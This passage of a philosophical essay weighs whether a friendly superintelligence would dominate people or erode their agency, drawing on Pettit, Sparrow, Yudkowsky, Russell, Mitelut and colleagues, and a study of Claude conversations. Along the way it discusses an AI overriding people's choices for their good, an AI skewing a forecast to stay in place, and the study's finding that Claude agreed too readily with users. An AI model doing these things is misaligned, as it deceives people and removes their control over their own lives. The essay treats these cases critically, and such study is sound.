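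A powerful person's kindness doesn't stop others from depending on that person's will. Pettit mentions Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over Nora. Even if he were entirely well disposed to her and sorry to have this power, she would still depend on his will.

### The steps of Sparrow's argument

Luck sets out the argument as a series of premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

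1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third step is Pettit's definition. The fourth comes from the people who worry most about unfriendly AI, who want a superintelligence to be friendly because they expect it to get around any attempt to limit its power. But if only its friendliness stops it from harming us, we are at its mercy. Sparrow concluded that anyone who expects AI research to produce a superintelligence has a strong reason to want the research stopped.

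The second step is the least secure of the five. People can want freedom and still give some of it up, as volunteers do when they join an army. So the argument gives us a reason not to want the AI, but it doesn't show that this reason outweighs the cures and the wealth. Sparrow partly accepted this. He allowed that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thought we should regard that prospect as a threat.

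### Kind, obedient or unable to harm

Sparrow argued that an AI that interfered only for our good would still dominate us, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. This is convincing if we accept Pettit's definition, under which domination is absent only if something *forces* the powerful to respect people's interests, as those people judge them. Suppose the AI closes the potter's kiln for a month because it has found a crack that could injure her. It respects her interests by choice and by its own judgement, and she has nobody to appeal to if she thinks the crack is harmless.

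The AI might instead leave the decisions to people and only carry them out, like an executive that obeys a legislature. The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes a world of this kind. Alice runs a company in an economy full of superintelligences trained to follow instructions, and she still meaningfully controls the company and its AI. Sparrow replied that the government of a free society must listen to its citizens, and that they must also be able to stop it when it fails to persuade them, if necessary by overthrowing it. An AI that obeys because it wants to obey meets only the first requirement.

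Sparrow's objection depends on whether people could really stop the AI. If the villagers can switch it off and run the mill without it, they control it and the objection fails. But even a formal right to switch it off may give them little control. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. If the villagers voted every few years on whether to keep the AI, they would probably rely on its own forecast of how they would manage without it. A slightly too pessimistic forecast would be interference, because it misrepresents an option, and they might never notice. An honest AI would not mislead them this way, but they would still depend on its honesty.

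Dividing the power among many AIs, as in Alice's world, could help if each was able to restrain the others. Whether it helped would depend on what the AIs knew about one another. Pettit imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each knows that the rest would back him up if he told the newcomer to get out. In the same way, a hundred AIs could jointly dominate the villagers if each knew that the other ninety-nine would take its side.

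The remaining reply is that designers could build the AI so that it could never want to harm us. Sparrow answered that such an AI could still harm us if it wanted to. He also doubted that a mind with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could fix a superintelligence's desires. If the AI's fixed idea of our interests was slightly wrong, nobody could correct it.

The doubt about agency is weak. As Luck says, you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. The rest of Sparrow's answer mostly concerns whether the design is feasible and safe. It is weaker on the definition, because a power to interfere *at will* seems to require a will that could turn against us. Sparrow himself granted that an AI that could not act against our interests would leave us free.

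This is where Pettit's argument is weakest, but designers would have to choose carefully what the AI is unable to do. Williamson's humanoids presumably can't want to harm anyone, yet they ruin Underhill's life by protecting him. An AI could be unable to wish the potter any harm and still close her kiln every week. To satisfy Pettit, it would have to be unable to override her refusal, even when it thought the refusal foolish, which means she could overrule it.

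### Rivers, governments and God

Sparrow's argument may prove too much, because people already live at the mercy of things much stronger than they are, such as a river that can drown a village. Republicans reply that only an agent can dominate anyone, and a river has no will. But Pettit thinks that nature can deprive people of what they need to use their freedom, and that the state should then help them. So a republican has a reason to welcome an AI that controls floods.

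Suppose the AI controls a village's floods with a dam that it could open whenever it liked. The villagers are much less likely to drown, but for the first time they have a reason not to annoy whoever controls the water. Pettit distinguishes the worry about how probable the harm is from the worry about being in somebody's power, which remains however improbable the harm becomes. This is a good distinction, but it doesn't settle which worry should count for more. Most of the villagers would surely accept the dam if floods had been killing their children.

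Governments are a harder case because they do have wills. In a 2023 book, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that on the republican account you are never free from domination, because enough other people acting together could always overpower you. Pettit replies that people who could combine against you don't dominate you unless they have actually formed an agent with power over you. A state, however, is already such an agent, and republicans have worried for centuries about how to control it.

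Sparrow's argument therefore counts against many existing governments, at least in how they treat people who can't contest what they do. A republican would readily accept this, but it doesn't make the AI any more acceptable. The AI would also be harder to resist than most tyrants, because an AI that runs its own machines doesn't depend on soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey.

Kolodny reaches a different verdict because he thinks people object most to being a master's inferior, which he calls subordination, and that only humans can subordinate other humans. On his account, Nora would have no complaint if Torvald regretted his power and never used it. The villagers could not be an AI's inferiors in this sense, though they could be the inferiors of whoever controlled it. Kolodny allows that living under an alien power may also be objectionable, but he thinks subordination is more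 clearly so. Pettit answers that a slave's main complaint is surely about what his master can do to him. That seems right about slaves, but it is less obvious that people would have the same main complaint about an AI that was never cruel and didn't look down on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that theorists who agree domination is bad still disagree about which kinds matter most.

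Luck tests the argument by applying it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in our choices at any time, and we could never overthrow him. If a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so would God, and so would a very advanced and very kind alien civilisation. Yet many people hope that God exists, and it would be odd to hope that no such aliens exist. Luck suggests changing the first premise to say that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

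Luck supports this with a story about the future. Humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to protect its comforts by attacking every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. An AI that can act against human interests prevents the attacks, so it is clearly better than one that can't. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because children would lose care and intimacy without it.

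The story shows that it can be right to stop people by force, but republicans already believe this about murderers. They object to an enforcer who answers to nobody. Readers know the AI has good reasons because Luck tells them so, but the people it stopped would have only the AI's own assurance. The comparison with parents is also limited, since children grow up and other adults can step in when a parent is cruel. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of agent to dominate us.

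Hoping that God exists also differs from building an AI, because a believer doesn't put God in charge. Villagers who build an AI that nobody can remove are choosing a master for their descendants, who may not want one.

### Rules in place of a manager

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a Friendly AI could safely hold unlimited power, but he disliked the idea of being managed by one. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

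In his 2004 essay on CEV, Yudkowsky suggested a way to avoid this. The AI would choose a small set of background rules rather than try to perfect every detail of people's lives. These rules would work like laws of nature, not legislation. One present rule is that people get older, become weaker and die, and he thought the AI could improve on that. People should be able to learn all the new rules in a reasonable time and use them for their own purposes.

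Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He had once assumed that judges follow precedent out of respect for the past, and was surprised to learn that they do it to be predictable. People can sign contracts and make plans if they know what the courts will do. An AI could help in the same way, by providing stable conditions in which people improve their own lives. More direct help can weaken them. Some people stop trying when they expect a rescue, like the heirs of a large trust fund. Help can also be so thorough that nothing a person does makes any difference.

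Yudkowsky's example of the second problem is an AI that makes sure you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Although the gift is small, your work made no difference to what you ended up with, because if you had stayed in bed, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. If the AI instead gave you $1,000,000 whatever you did, you would finish with $1,999,750 if you worked and $1,000,000 if you stayed in bed, so your work would gain you $999,750. Yudkowsky concluded that the more generous AI interferes less with your life.

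This seems right, though he made it sound more mysterious than it is by saying that people care about the exact procedure the AI uses. A reader suggested more simply that people care about what the AI would have done if they had worked more or less. On this view, the potter could object if the AI quietly found a buyer for every pot she made, good or bad.

Stable rules also give people less reason to grovel. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity doesn't make exceptions. If the AI never made exceptions either, the villagers would gain nothing by flattering it. One commenter doubted that good rules could be so simple. "Nobody dies in an accident" is easy to learn, but a mind would still have to decide in each person's case what counts as an accident, and then catch the falling climber.

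In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky went further and imagined an AI that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He refused to program this into an AI because he thought the choice belonged to humanity. The economist Robin Hanson commented that many people would still regard the project as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that a person who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as one who seizes all of it. That is true, but the others might still ask who gave him the right to divide it.

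While the AI is in the background, it still dominates people even though it no longer interferes, because it could come back and change the rules. Even an agent that follows fixed plans can dominate people. In Pettit's example, lifesavers on a beach have a ready plan for each kind of emergency, but they would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

If the AI really vanished and nobody could bring it back, its domination would end. Until then, people would have to trust it to judge when they no longer needed it. Afterwards, somebody might be able to change the rules, and everyone else would need protection from that person. Rules that nobody could change would prevent anyone from using them to dominate others, but people would be stuck with any mistakes. This is lock-in, a choice that later people can't undo. Yudkowsky made CEV replaceable to avoid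 it.

### An AI that loves people

The philosopher Michael Prinzing agrees with republicans that the relationship between people and the AI matters, but his solution depends on how the AI feels about us. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, he proposes giving the AI the goal of loving humanity. As it became more intelligent, it would better understand what love is and how a loving agent behaves. He hopes this will prevent what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiations", which follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. He also thinks his proposal is more practical than CEV, because an AI can study real loving relationships, whereas nobody has ever observed an extrapolated volition.

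Prinzing uses "love" to mean the love between close friends or family, together with compassion for people in need. In psychological studies from several cultures, people consistently treat trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. The only strictly necessary feature seems to be that you are invested in the other person's well-being for her own sake. The AI would love everyone equally, so it would not help Abe ruin Bea. If a hermit and a hedge fund manager wanted different societies, it could give each of them part of the planet.

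A benevolent AI would not always do what people asked. In Prinzing's example, Bea wants a house by the sea, and Abe, who loves her, doesn't give her one because he thinks it would be bad for her. Abe's refusal is harmless, since Bea can still buy a house from somebody else. But if an AI did all the building and owned all the land, its refusal would mean Bea could never live by the sea.

Prinzing expects the AI to be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of the good, because autonomy is an important part of well-being. The AI could still override someone's choice if it expected a large enough gain in the rest of their well-being. Elsewhere he says that love also sets limits. You can't kill a man for his organs and claim that you loved him, however many lives you save. It would be hard for him to add that love never overrides the firm refusal of a competent adult, because loving parents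 and spouses often hide the cigarettes or cancel the trip, and most of us would say that they love the person anyway. So love as he defines it includes concern for people's choices but doesn't require deferring to them.

He also thinks people largely agree about which things are good for a person and disagree mainly about why. That is true of food and company, but much less true of the experience machine.

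Prinzing sees a further benefit in his proposal. A loving superintelligence could do wonderful things for its friends and might withdraw from people who demanded that it hate their enemies, so people would have a powerful incentive to get on with each other. The prospect of losing the AI's help might well make the world more peaceful, but it would also give everyone a strong reason to stay on the AI's good side, which the eyeball test is supposed to rule out. Sparrow expected people to work at pleasing even a friendly AI, much as cats and dogs work at pleasing us.

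### Autonomy for its results and freedom as a requirement

Suppose a villager's life is worth 60 without the AI. With it, her life is worth 90 if the AI stays kind and 0 if it turns cruel. If she values autonomy only for its results, she should accept the AI whenever *p*, the chance that it turns cruel, is below one in three, because 90(1 − *p*) is then greater than 60.

She should also count the harms of dependence, such as flattering the AI, feeling anxious and dropping plans because it might disapprove. If she deducts 10 points for these harms while the AI is kind, she should accept only a chance below one in four. These harms disappear if she trusts the AI completely or doesn't know about its power, but the domination remains. If she thinks freedom from domination is itself part of a good life, she should deduct something for that too. Deducting 20 points in total instead of 10 lowers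 the limit to one in seven.

A villager who treats freedom from domination as a requirement would refuse even if the chance were zero. Her refusal is easiest to defend when people can get most of the benefits another way, say from weaker AIs that they can switch off. It is much harder to defend if an epidemic is killing the village and only the superintelligence can stop it, because she would be letting her neighbours die so that nobody had a master. Sparrow's concession about becoming pets seems unavoidable in such a case.

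Another reason for refusing applies even if the AI never misuses its power. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue argues that rule by the most knowledgeable would deny a people the chance of collective moral achievement. If the AI settled the dispute between the sixty villagers who want leisure and the forty who don't, the settlement might be fair, but the villagers would not have worked it out together. Someone who cares about this could let the AI give advice but would still object to its rule.

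The villagers might also vote unanimously to put the AI in charge permanently. For someone who cares about results, the vote is good evidence that the villagers expect to do well. For someone who regards freedom as a requirement, it resembles a contract to become a slave. Mill thought nobody should be able to make such a contract, because a person who sells himself gives up the freedom that would justify letting him choose. The vote would also bind children who had no part in it. Voting again every ten years would help only if the villagers could remove the AI when they voted against it.

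## An AI that fulfils requests while people lose control of their lives

The villagers could keep the power to remove their AI and never want to use it. Suppose it coerces nobody and does whatever people ask. It writes their letters, plans their budgets and tells them how to repair their marriages, and they keep coming back because the help is good. After twenty years they decide very little for themselves, and they would decide badly if they had to. The AI has met every request, so it is hard to say whether anything has gone wrong, and if so, what.

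### An AI that learns what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed an AI that would suit such a village. Its only goal is to satisfy people's preferences, which include everything they might care about, however far in the future. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from people's behaviour. Russell expected this uncertainty to keep it cooperative. If the potter reaches for the off switch, an AI certain of its goal has a reason to stop her, but an uncertain one can take her action as a sign that it was about to do something she wouldn't like.

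This improves on a fixed list of values, because the AI can correct its idea of what people want. But it also influences what they want. Suppose it suggests mountaineering to the potter all winter and she takes it up in spring. The AI may have discovered a preference or created one, and her behaviour looks the same either way. Russell knew about this problem, and thought that social media software designed to select content for clicks gets more of them by making users more predictable. Banning all influence on preferences would not work, since it would rule out even teaching a child to read.

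### How good advice can narrow a life

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that an AI can follow people's intentions, tell them the truth and have no desire for power, and still reduce their agency. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them.

Part of their argument is about how people judge whether they are in control. We usually feel that we caused something if we thought of it first and it turned out as we expected. This feeling is useful but fallible, and experimenters have produced a false sense of control by priming people. So people may approve of advice that is taking control away from them, and an AI that aims at their approval gets no sign of the problem. It also has a reason to prefer people with simple goals, because it can satisfy those goals more reliably.

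Mitelut and colleagues write a person's agency as a sum,

F = f(g1) + f(g2) + … + f(gk),

where the *g*s are the goals open to her and *f* scores each one by how much it would add to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Suppose the potter has three goals, pottery, music and mountaineering, each with a score of 10, so her agency is 30. The AI makes mountaineering easier, which raises its score to 25, but ends her chance of living as a potter. Her total rises to 35.

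The proposal multiplies a goal's remaining score by a penalty factor if the goal has declined. This is meant to stop a gain in one goal from excusing the loss of another. But pottery's remaining score is zero, and multiplying it by any factor gives zero, so the total stays at 35 and the AI's action still counts as an improvement. The penalty would work better if it applied to the amount lost. Subtracting 2 points for each point lost would bring the total down to 15, and the AI would have a reason to leave pottery alone.

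They want an AI to make this calculation separately from its assigned task, and for everyone its actions affect. They admit this would take a great deal of computing, so they suggest the AI could start by checking its actions against basic human rights.

Their simulations show how options might disappear. In the simplest one, a person chooses at random among four actions with the same average reward. One always gives 1, and the others give 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 once in a hundred. An AI observes 10,000 choices and estimates each action's value. It rated them best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time respectively, so it favoured some actions over others even though their average rewards were equal.

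In another simulation, the person chose among four actions, and the value she placed on each drifted at random. Without an AI, she kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the action it estimated she valued most and slightly increased how much she valued it. This nudge was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but she ended up choosing one action almost all the time.

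Such a weak influence can matter because nudges in the same direction add up, as a rough calculation shows. If each random push moves a value 1 unit up or down, most pushes cancel out, and 10,000 of them typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 units in the same direction move it 50 units.

The result depends on the assumptions that the simulated person trusts the AI, never gets bored, and has no friends who recommend something else. She lost fewer options, but still some, when the AI relied only on her original values. When the modellers limited how far the AI could lower any value, she kept more options, a result they call trivial.

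The simulation also equates using fewer options with losing agency. Someone who gives up three hobbies to become a potter uses fewer options too, but most of us would say she is directing her life. The person with the AI even earned more reward than the person without it, which a hedonist could count in the AI's favour. The problem seems to be that the person with the AI would probably not have settled on this action without the nudge, and has no way of noticing the nudge.

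### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for signs that users were losing control of their lives. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They regard a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They could rarely tell all this from a transcript, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower someone. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose match on such a short scale.

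Only about 0.076 per cent of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still. The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort at least one of the three, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up some 40 per cent of use. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would still be 76,000 of them.

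When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected, and seldom by making things up. Other users asked it to judge their partners, or had it write every message to somebody they were courting and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. Some later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. The real figures are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the AI.

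The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs up more often than average. The approval rate was below average when the user showed signs of having acted against her values, but above average when she showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, presumably because she didn't know they were false.

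This is a problem for Russell's proposal, because an AI that treats approval as evidence of what people want would learn to do more of what they approve of. It could also learn from their regret, but only if they discover the mistake and their later behaviour reveals it.

Training does not necessarily make the problem worse. A preference model predicts which answers people will like and helps to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of such replies much. The prompts were not typical of real use, but the result suggests that developers face less pressure than the users' ratings imply.

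In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise could be due to changes in Claude, in what people confide to it, or in who leaves ratings, and the researchers could not separate these. Signs of actual disempowerment increased that summer and then fell.

These findings don't show whether people are getting worse at making decisions, because the study examined each conversation separately and could not track anyone's judgement over time. The users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first may have been struggling before they ever used it. The study is good evidence that people hand over personal decisions and often like the result, and that severe cases are a small minority, but it is weak evidence about how twenty years of this would affect a village.

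### When losing a skill matters

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to understand the world, to judge what matters to her, or to act accordingly. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, but they can still go where they want with GPS. The researchers also don't object to deference in itself, since patients often have good reason to follow their doctors' advice.

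Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the stricter view that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy. He imagines an AI that always acts in humanity's best interests and compares its role to that of a conservator, who makes decisions for somebody who can't. As the AI improves, people get better results by letting it decide, so they do. They then lose practice, which gives them even less reason to decide for themselves.

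Krook uses the example of the "happy slave" to support his claim that happiness can never make up for lost autonomy. American slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were happy, so had no complaint. Krook replies with Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This refutes the slaveholders, but it doesn't support Krook's claim about happiness, because Douglass denied that the slaves were happy. Enslaved people also hadn't chosen their condition, whereas a villager who asks an AI to plan her week has chosen to do so, and she can take the job back while she still knows how to do it.

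A more precise test comes from London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They use the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. It judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be, and not only by what they own or how they feel. London and Heidari write this as

b = f(x; s, c),

where *x* is a person's resources, *s* the relevant features of her society, *c* her own characteristics and *f* the way she uses them. The result, *b*, is the combination of activities and states that makes up her way of life. The potter's resources include clay and a kiln, her characteristics include skill, and her society includes neighbours who use pots. Her freedom is the set of all the lives she could choose.

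London and Heidari set two conditions that any acceptable interaction between a person and an AI must meet. First, it must leave the person able to live at least one life that meets a minimum standard for basic capabilities, such as health, friendship and control over her surroundings. Second, for each of the lives that were best by her own considered values before the interaction, a life at least as good must still be available to her afterwards. A life is among her best if no other available life is better in one respect and at least as good in the rest, so her values don't all have to be put on a single scale.

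Suppose the potter cares about craft and family. Life as a potter scores 8 for craft and 5 for family, and a life of leisure scores 3 and 9. Each life scores higher on one value, so both are among her best lives. The AI then gives everyone free pots. This raises the life of leisure to 4 and 10, but if she stays a potter, her craft score falls to 5 because nobody needs her work. She no longer has any life that scores at least 8 for craft and 5 for family. The AI has therefore failed the second condition, even though she never used the AI and nobody interfered with her equipment.

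This explains her complaint well, but taken literally, the condition is too strict, because it would also have protected ferrymen from losing work to bridges. A village needs a further rule about which losses people have to accept from their neighbours' choices.

The model also evaluates one interaction at a time and treats a person's skills and values as fixed during it. Each day's help could pass both tests even if ten years of it destroyed the potter's skill. London and Heidari recognise that people develop their characteristics through practice, and that relying on an AI for something important makes its failures more dangerous. We could apply the tests to all ten years, but we would then have to decide whether to judge the result by the potter's old values or her new ones.

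An AI that worried about her skills might refuse to help her. London and Heidari discuss when it is justified to interfere with a competent adult for their own good. In their example, a man is so absorbed in a conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who knows where he wants to go pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man is missing a relevant fact, and there is no time to tell him. Pulling him off is also a small burden compared with a trip in the wrong direction, though stopping the whole train would be too much.

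If any of these conditions is missing, the help is unjustified paternalism. An AI would be justified in stopping the potter from signing away her workshop by mistake if it had no time to explain. Refusing to write her letters just to keep her in practice would be unjustified, because the AI could tell her that she was losing the habit and let her decide. An AI can much more easily justify limiting its own influence, as in the last simulation, than limiting her requests.

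The harder case is a villager who has relied on the AI for so long that she can't make a considered choice. The AI would have to work out what she would choose if she could, but most of its evidence would come from choices it had helped her make.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could keep all their skills and still lose control of the institutions around them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without them. An employer has to treat workers well enough that they turn up, and a government needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI can replace all these people, the second reason disappears, and firms and states that refuse to use AI may lose out to those that do.

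Suppose the village's 100 people are equally productive and do all its work. If 30 of them go on strike, output falls by 30 per cent and the council has to listen. Once AI has taken over so much of the work that people produce only 1 per cent of output, the same strike reduces output by 0.3 per cent. The council may still listen out of decency or because it faces an election, but the strike no longer forces it to.

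States that live on oil revenue, which economists call rentier states, offer a partial precedent. Many respond poorly to their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them. The precedent is not decisive, since Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found any.

Losing control in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. If AI-run firms hold most of the wealth, they can influence laws and pay for much of what people read and watch, which affects what people vote for. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks but they may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. In the relative case, most people might not notice anything wrong.

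Before AI replaces people altogether, people may have to compete with teams that combine people and AI. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, think these teams could win because they are faster, even if their work doesn't express the values of their human members. For example, a newspaper could keep all its editors while AI made most of the editorial judgements.

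One objection is that people without jobs can still have power. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners also rely on officials to carry out the result of the vote. If AI replaced those officials, a vote would count only as much as the AI and its operators allowed.

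Another doubt is whether AI would keep improving while people gradually lost power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If the economy and the state started to work badly for people, they might also become worse at building power stations and computer chips, which would slow the process down. This is a good objection to the idea that absolute disempowerment is inevitable, but it has less force against relative disempowerment, in which the economy flourishes.

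The most hopeful reply is that AIs that really served people would warn them and help them organise. Whether they would do so depends on whom each AI serves. If the miller's AI serves the miller and the council's serves the council, each can fulfil every request it gets while the villagers together lose their influence, even if no one asked for that result.

### Chosen dependence and the thirty

If people choose to depend on AI, a hedonist would see no loss as long as they are happy. A desire theorist would say it depends on whether they would still want this arrangement if they understood it. A perfectionist would regret their unused abilities even if nobody else did. But perfectionists can accept a lot of dependence, since a surgeon who never grows her own food has more time for surgery.

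Even when each person chooses freely, the overall result may be one that nobody chose. Suppose the village's human surgeon performs 80 operations a year and needs at least 50 to stay competent. If 60 per cent of her patients switch to the AI, she has 32 operations left and loses her skill. The patients who stayed with her can then no longer choose a good human surgeon, and those who switched can't go back to one. This seems the best reason to count some freely chosen dependence as a loss, and it applies most strongly when people lose the ability to judge whether to go on depending.

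In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if they never needed to take any work back from machines. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs and people fill their time with hobbies, study and exercise. In deep redundancy, many of these activities lose their practical purpose too. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains. People could still do these things for their own sake, but they would no longer need to do them to get the results.

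This is the main worry of the thirty villagers who want to keep their trades. Bostrom is fairly optimistic. He thinks people would still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake, and that they could give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in for him doesn't help. The potter could aim to make a good bowl with her own hands. This would be enough for some of the thirty, particularly those who like the work more than being useful.

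Others want somebody to need what they make. Bostrom thinks some such purposes could survive, because people can care about who does a thing as well as how well it turns out. If a grandmother wants a bowl that her granddaughter made, no machine can supply it. Traditions and promises can also require a particular person's effort. But this would give the thirty work only as long as their neighbours really had such wishes. A carpenter who mends the village's roofs will find it harder than the potter to be needed in this way, since most people just want a dry house.

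The thirty might have a more practical use if the village wanted to be able to manage without its AI. The village could pay the surgeon to keep operating and the carpenter to train apprentices, much as ships hold lifeboat drills. Some patients would get slightly worse operations, so they would have to be volunteers. This would give the trades a real purpose, as long as the villagers believed they might one day need those skills. If the AI were certain never to fail, the only reason to practise would be to remain able to refuse its help.

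## A separate world for each person

The villagers who want their days free and the villagers who want to keep their trades get in each other's way because they live in the same place. If everyone had a world of their own, the potter could have customers who needed her pots while her neighbours enjoyed their leisure. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes that superintelligent AI should give each person such a world.

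### The proposal

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divides the task of aligning an AI with humanity into three problems. Designers have to learn what each person values, combine those values in a way everyone can accept, and build a system that acts on the result. He assumes somebody will solve the first problem. He considers the second the hardest and probably impossible, partly because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

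His solution is to give each person a separate simulated universe, so that no one's values have to be combined with anyone else's. An AI would keep adjusting each universe to its occupant's extrapolated volition. The simulation would be so detailed that the occupant could not tell it from reality by any test. The other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. An occupant could live as a king or a slave, ask for danger, and press an undo button after a mistake.

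People could enter these worlds with their bodies, which robots would look after, or as uploads, working copies of their minds in software. Uploads are easier to back up, alter and reset, but Yampolskiy thinks people who keep their bodies probably keep a stronger continuity of identity. Either way, he thinks people should probably forget they are in a simulation, so they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real.

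He claims that this arrangement is better for everybody except people who want others' values to be served less well, but the exception should be much wider. The potter doesn't wish anyone harm, but she wants her actual neighbours to use her pots, and a private world can only make her believe that they do. A man who hates cruelty may also care about what happens in worlds he will never visit.

### What people would still have to agree on

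All the private worlds run on computers in the world everybody shares. Yampolskiy would have a superintelligence manage that shared world as a kind of operating system. Whoever controls it could pause, read or rewrite any private world, so on Pettit's account even a woman who rules her own universe is dominated. Forgetting makes her position worse, because she can't challenge an operator she doesn't know about. Yampolskiy hopes that what happens in a personal universe will stay there, but he also calls the users' decisions a goldmine of data for assessing them.

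He counts it as an advantage that if the AI running one universe fails, the damage stays inside that universe. This is true of the separate AIs, but a failure in the shared system would affect everyone at once.

People would also need a rule for dividing the computers. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, so 100 villagers would be unlikely to run short. But he also suggests that copies of a person from different times in her life could each have a universe. If every copy gets an equal share, a villager who makes 900 copies of himself secures 901 of the 1,000 shares for himself and his copies. If copies get nothing, 900 beings with minds like his have no claim to go on existing.

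The treatment of simulated people is a more serious problem. Yampolskiy would let a user be malevolent, which is harmless if the victims feel nothing. But nobody knows whether something can behave exactly like a person for fifty years without feeling anything. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that an AI might create a person merely by predicting one in enough detail. His AI might need only rough predictions about billions of people. A private world would need more detailed simulations, because its occupant has to find each neighbour convincing.

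If the neighbours in a person's separate world can suffer, there must be a law against torturing them, which people have to agree on or somebody has to impose. Yudkowsky imagined a selfish majority voting to let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, including to create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would pass easily because the voters would lose nothing and the victims, who don't exist yet, couldn't vote.

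Real relationships could survive to some extent. Yampolskiy would let people visit one another's universes, or share one if they accept a common set of values. A shared universe suits each person less well than a private one, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option. Suppose the potter and her husband each value a private world at 100, a shared one at 80, and each other's company at 30. They stay together because that is worth 110 to each of them. If he comes to value her company at 15, staying is worth 95 to him, so he leaves, and she drops from 110 to 100.

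The AI could offer her a replica of him that still loved her. If the replica feels nothing, it cannot love her. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, argues that friendship requires reciprocity, which an AI can't provide if it lacks attitudes such as care and good intentions. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* would reject any account of friendship that included a fan's devotion to a celebrity, which isn't mutual, or Othello's trust in Iago, which rests on a pretence. A conscious replica could return her love without pretence. But the AI would then have created a person to console her, and made sure that he couldn't leave her as her husband did.

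### Starting with individuals or with everyone

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky had considered giving each person an individual wish. He thought humanity could sensibly end up with this arrangement, but he opposed starting with it, which he called a "one-way hatch". People can use a collective process to choose private worlds later, but if they begin in private worlds, they have no process for changing the rules that separate those worlds, so any mistake the programmers make in those rules is permanent.

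The programmers could easily be wrong about who counts as an individual. A collective process could later add chimpanzees, for example, but with a set of private worlds the original list would stay fixed.

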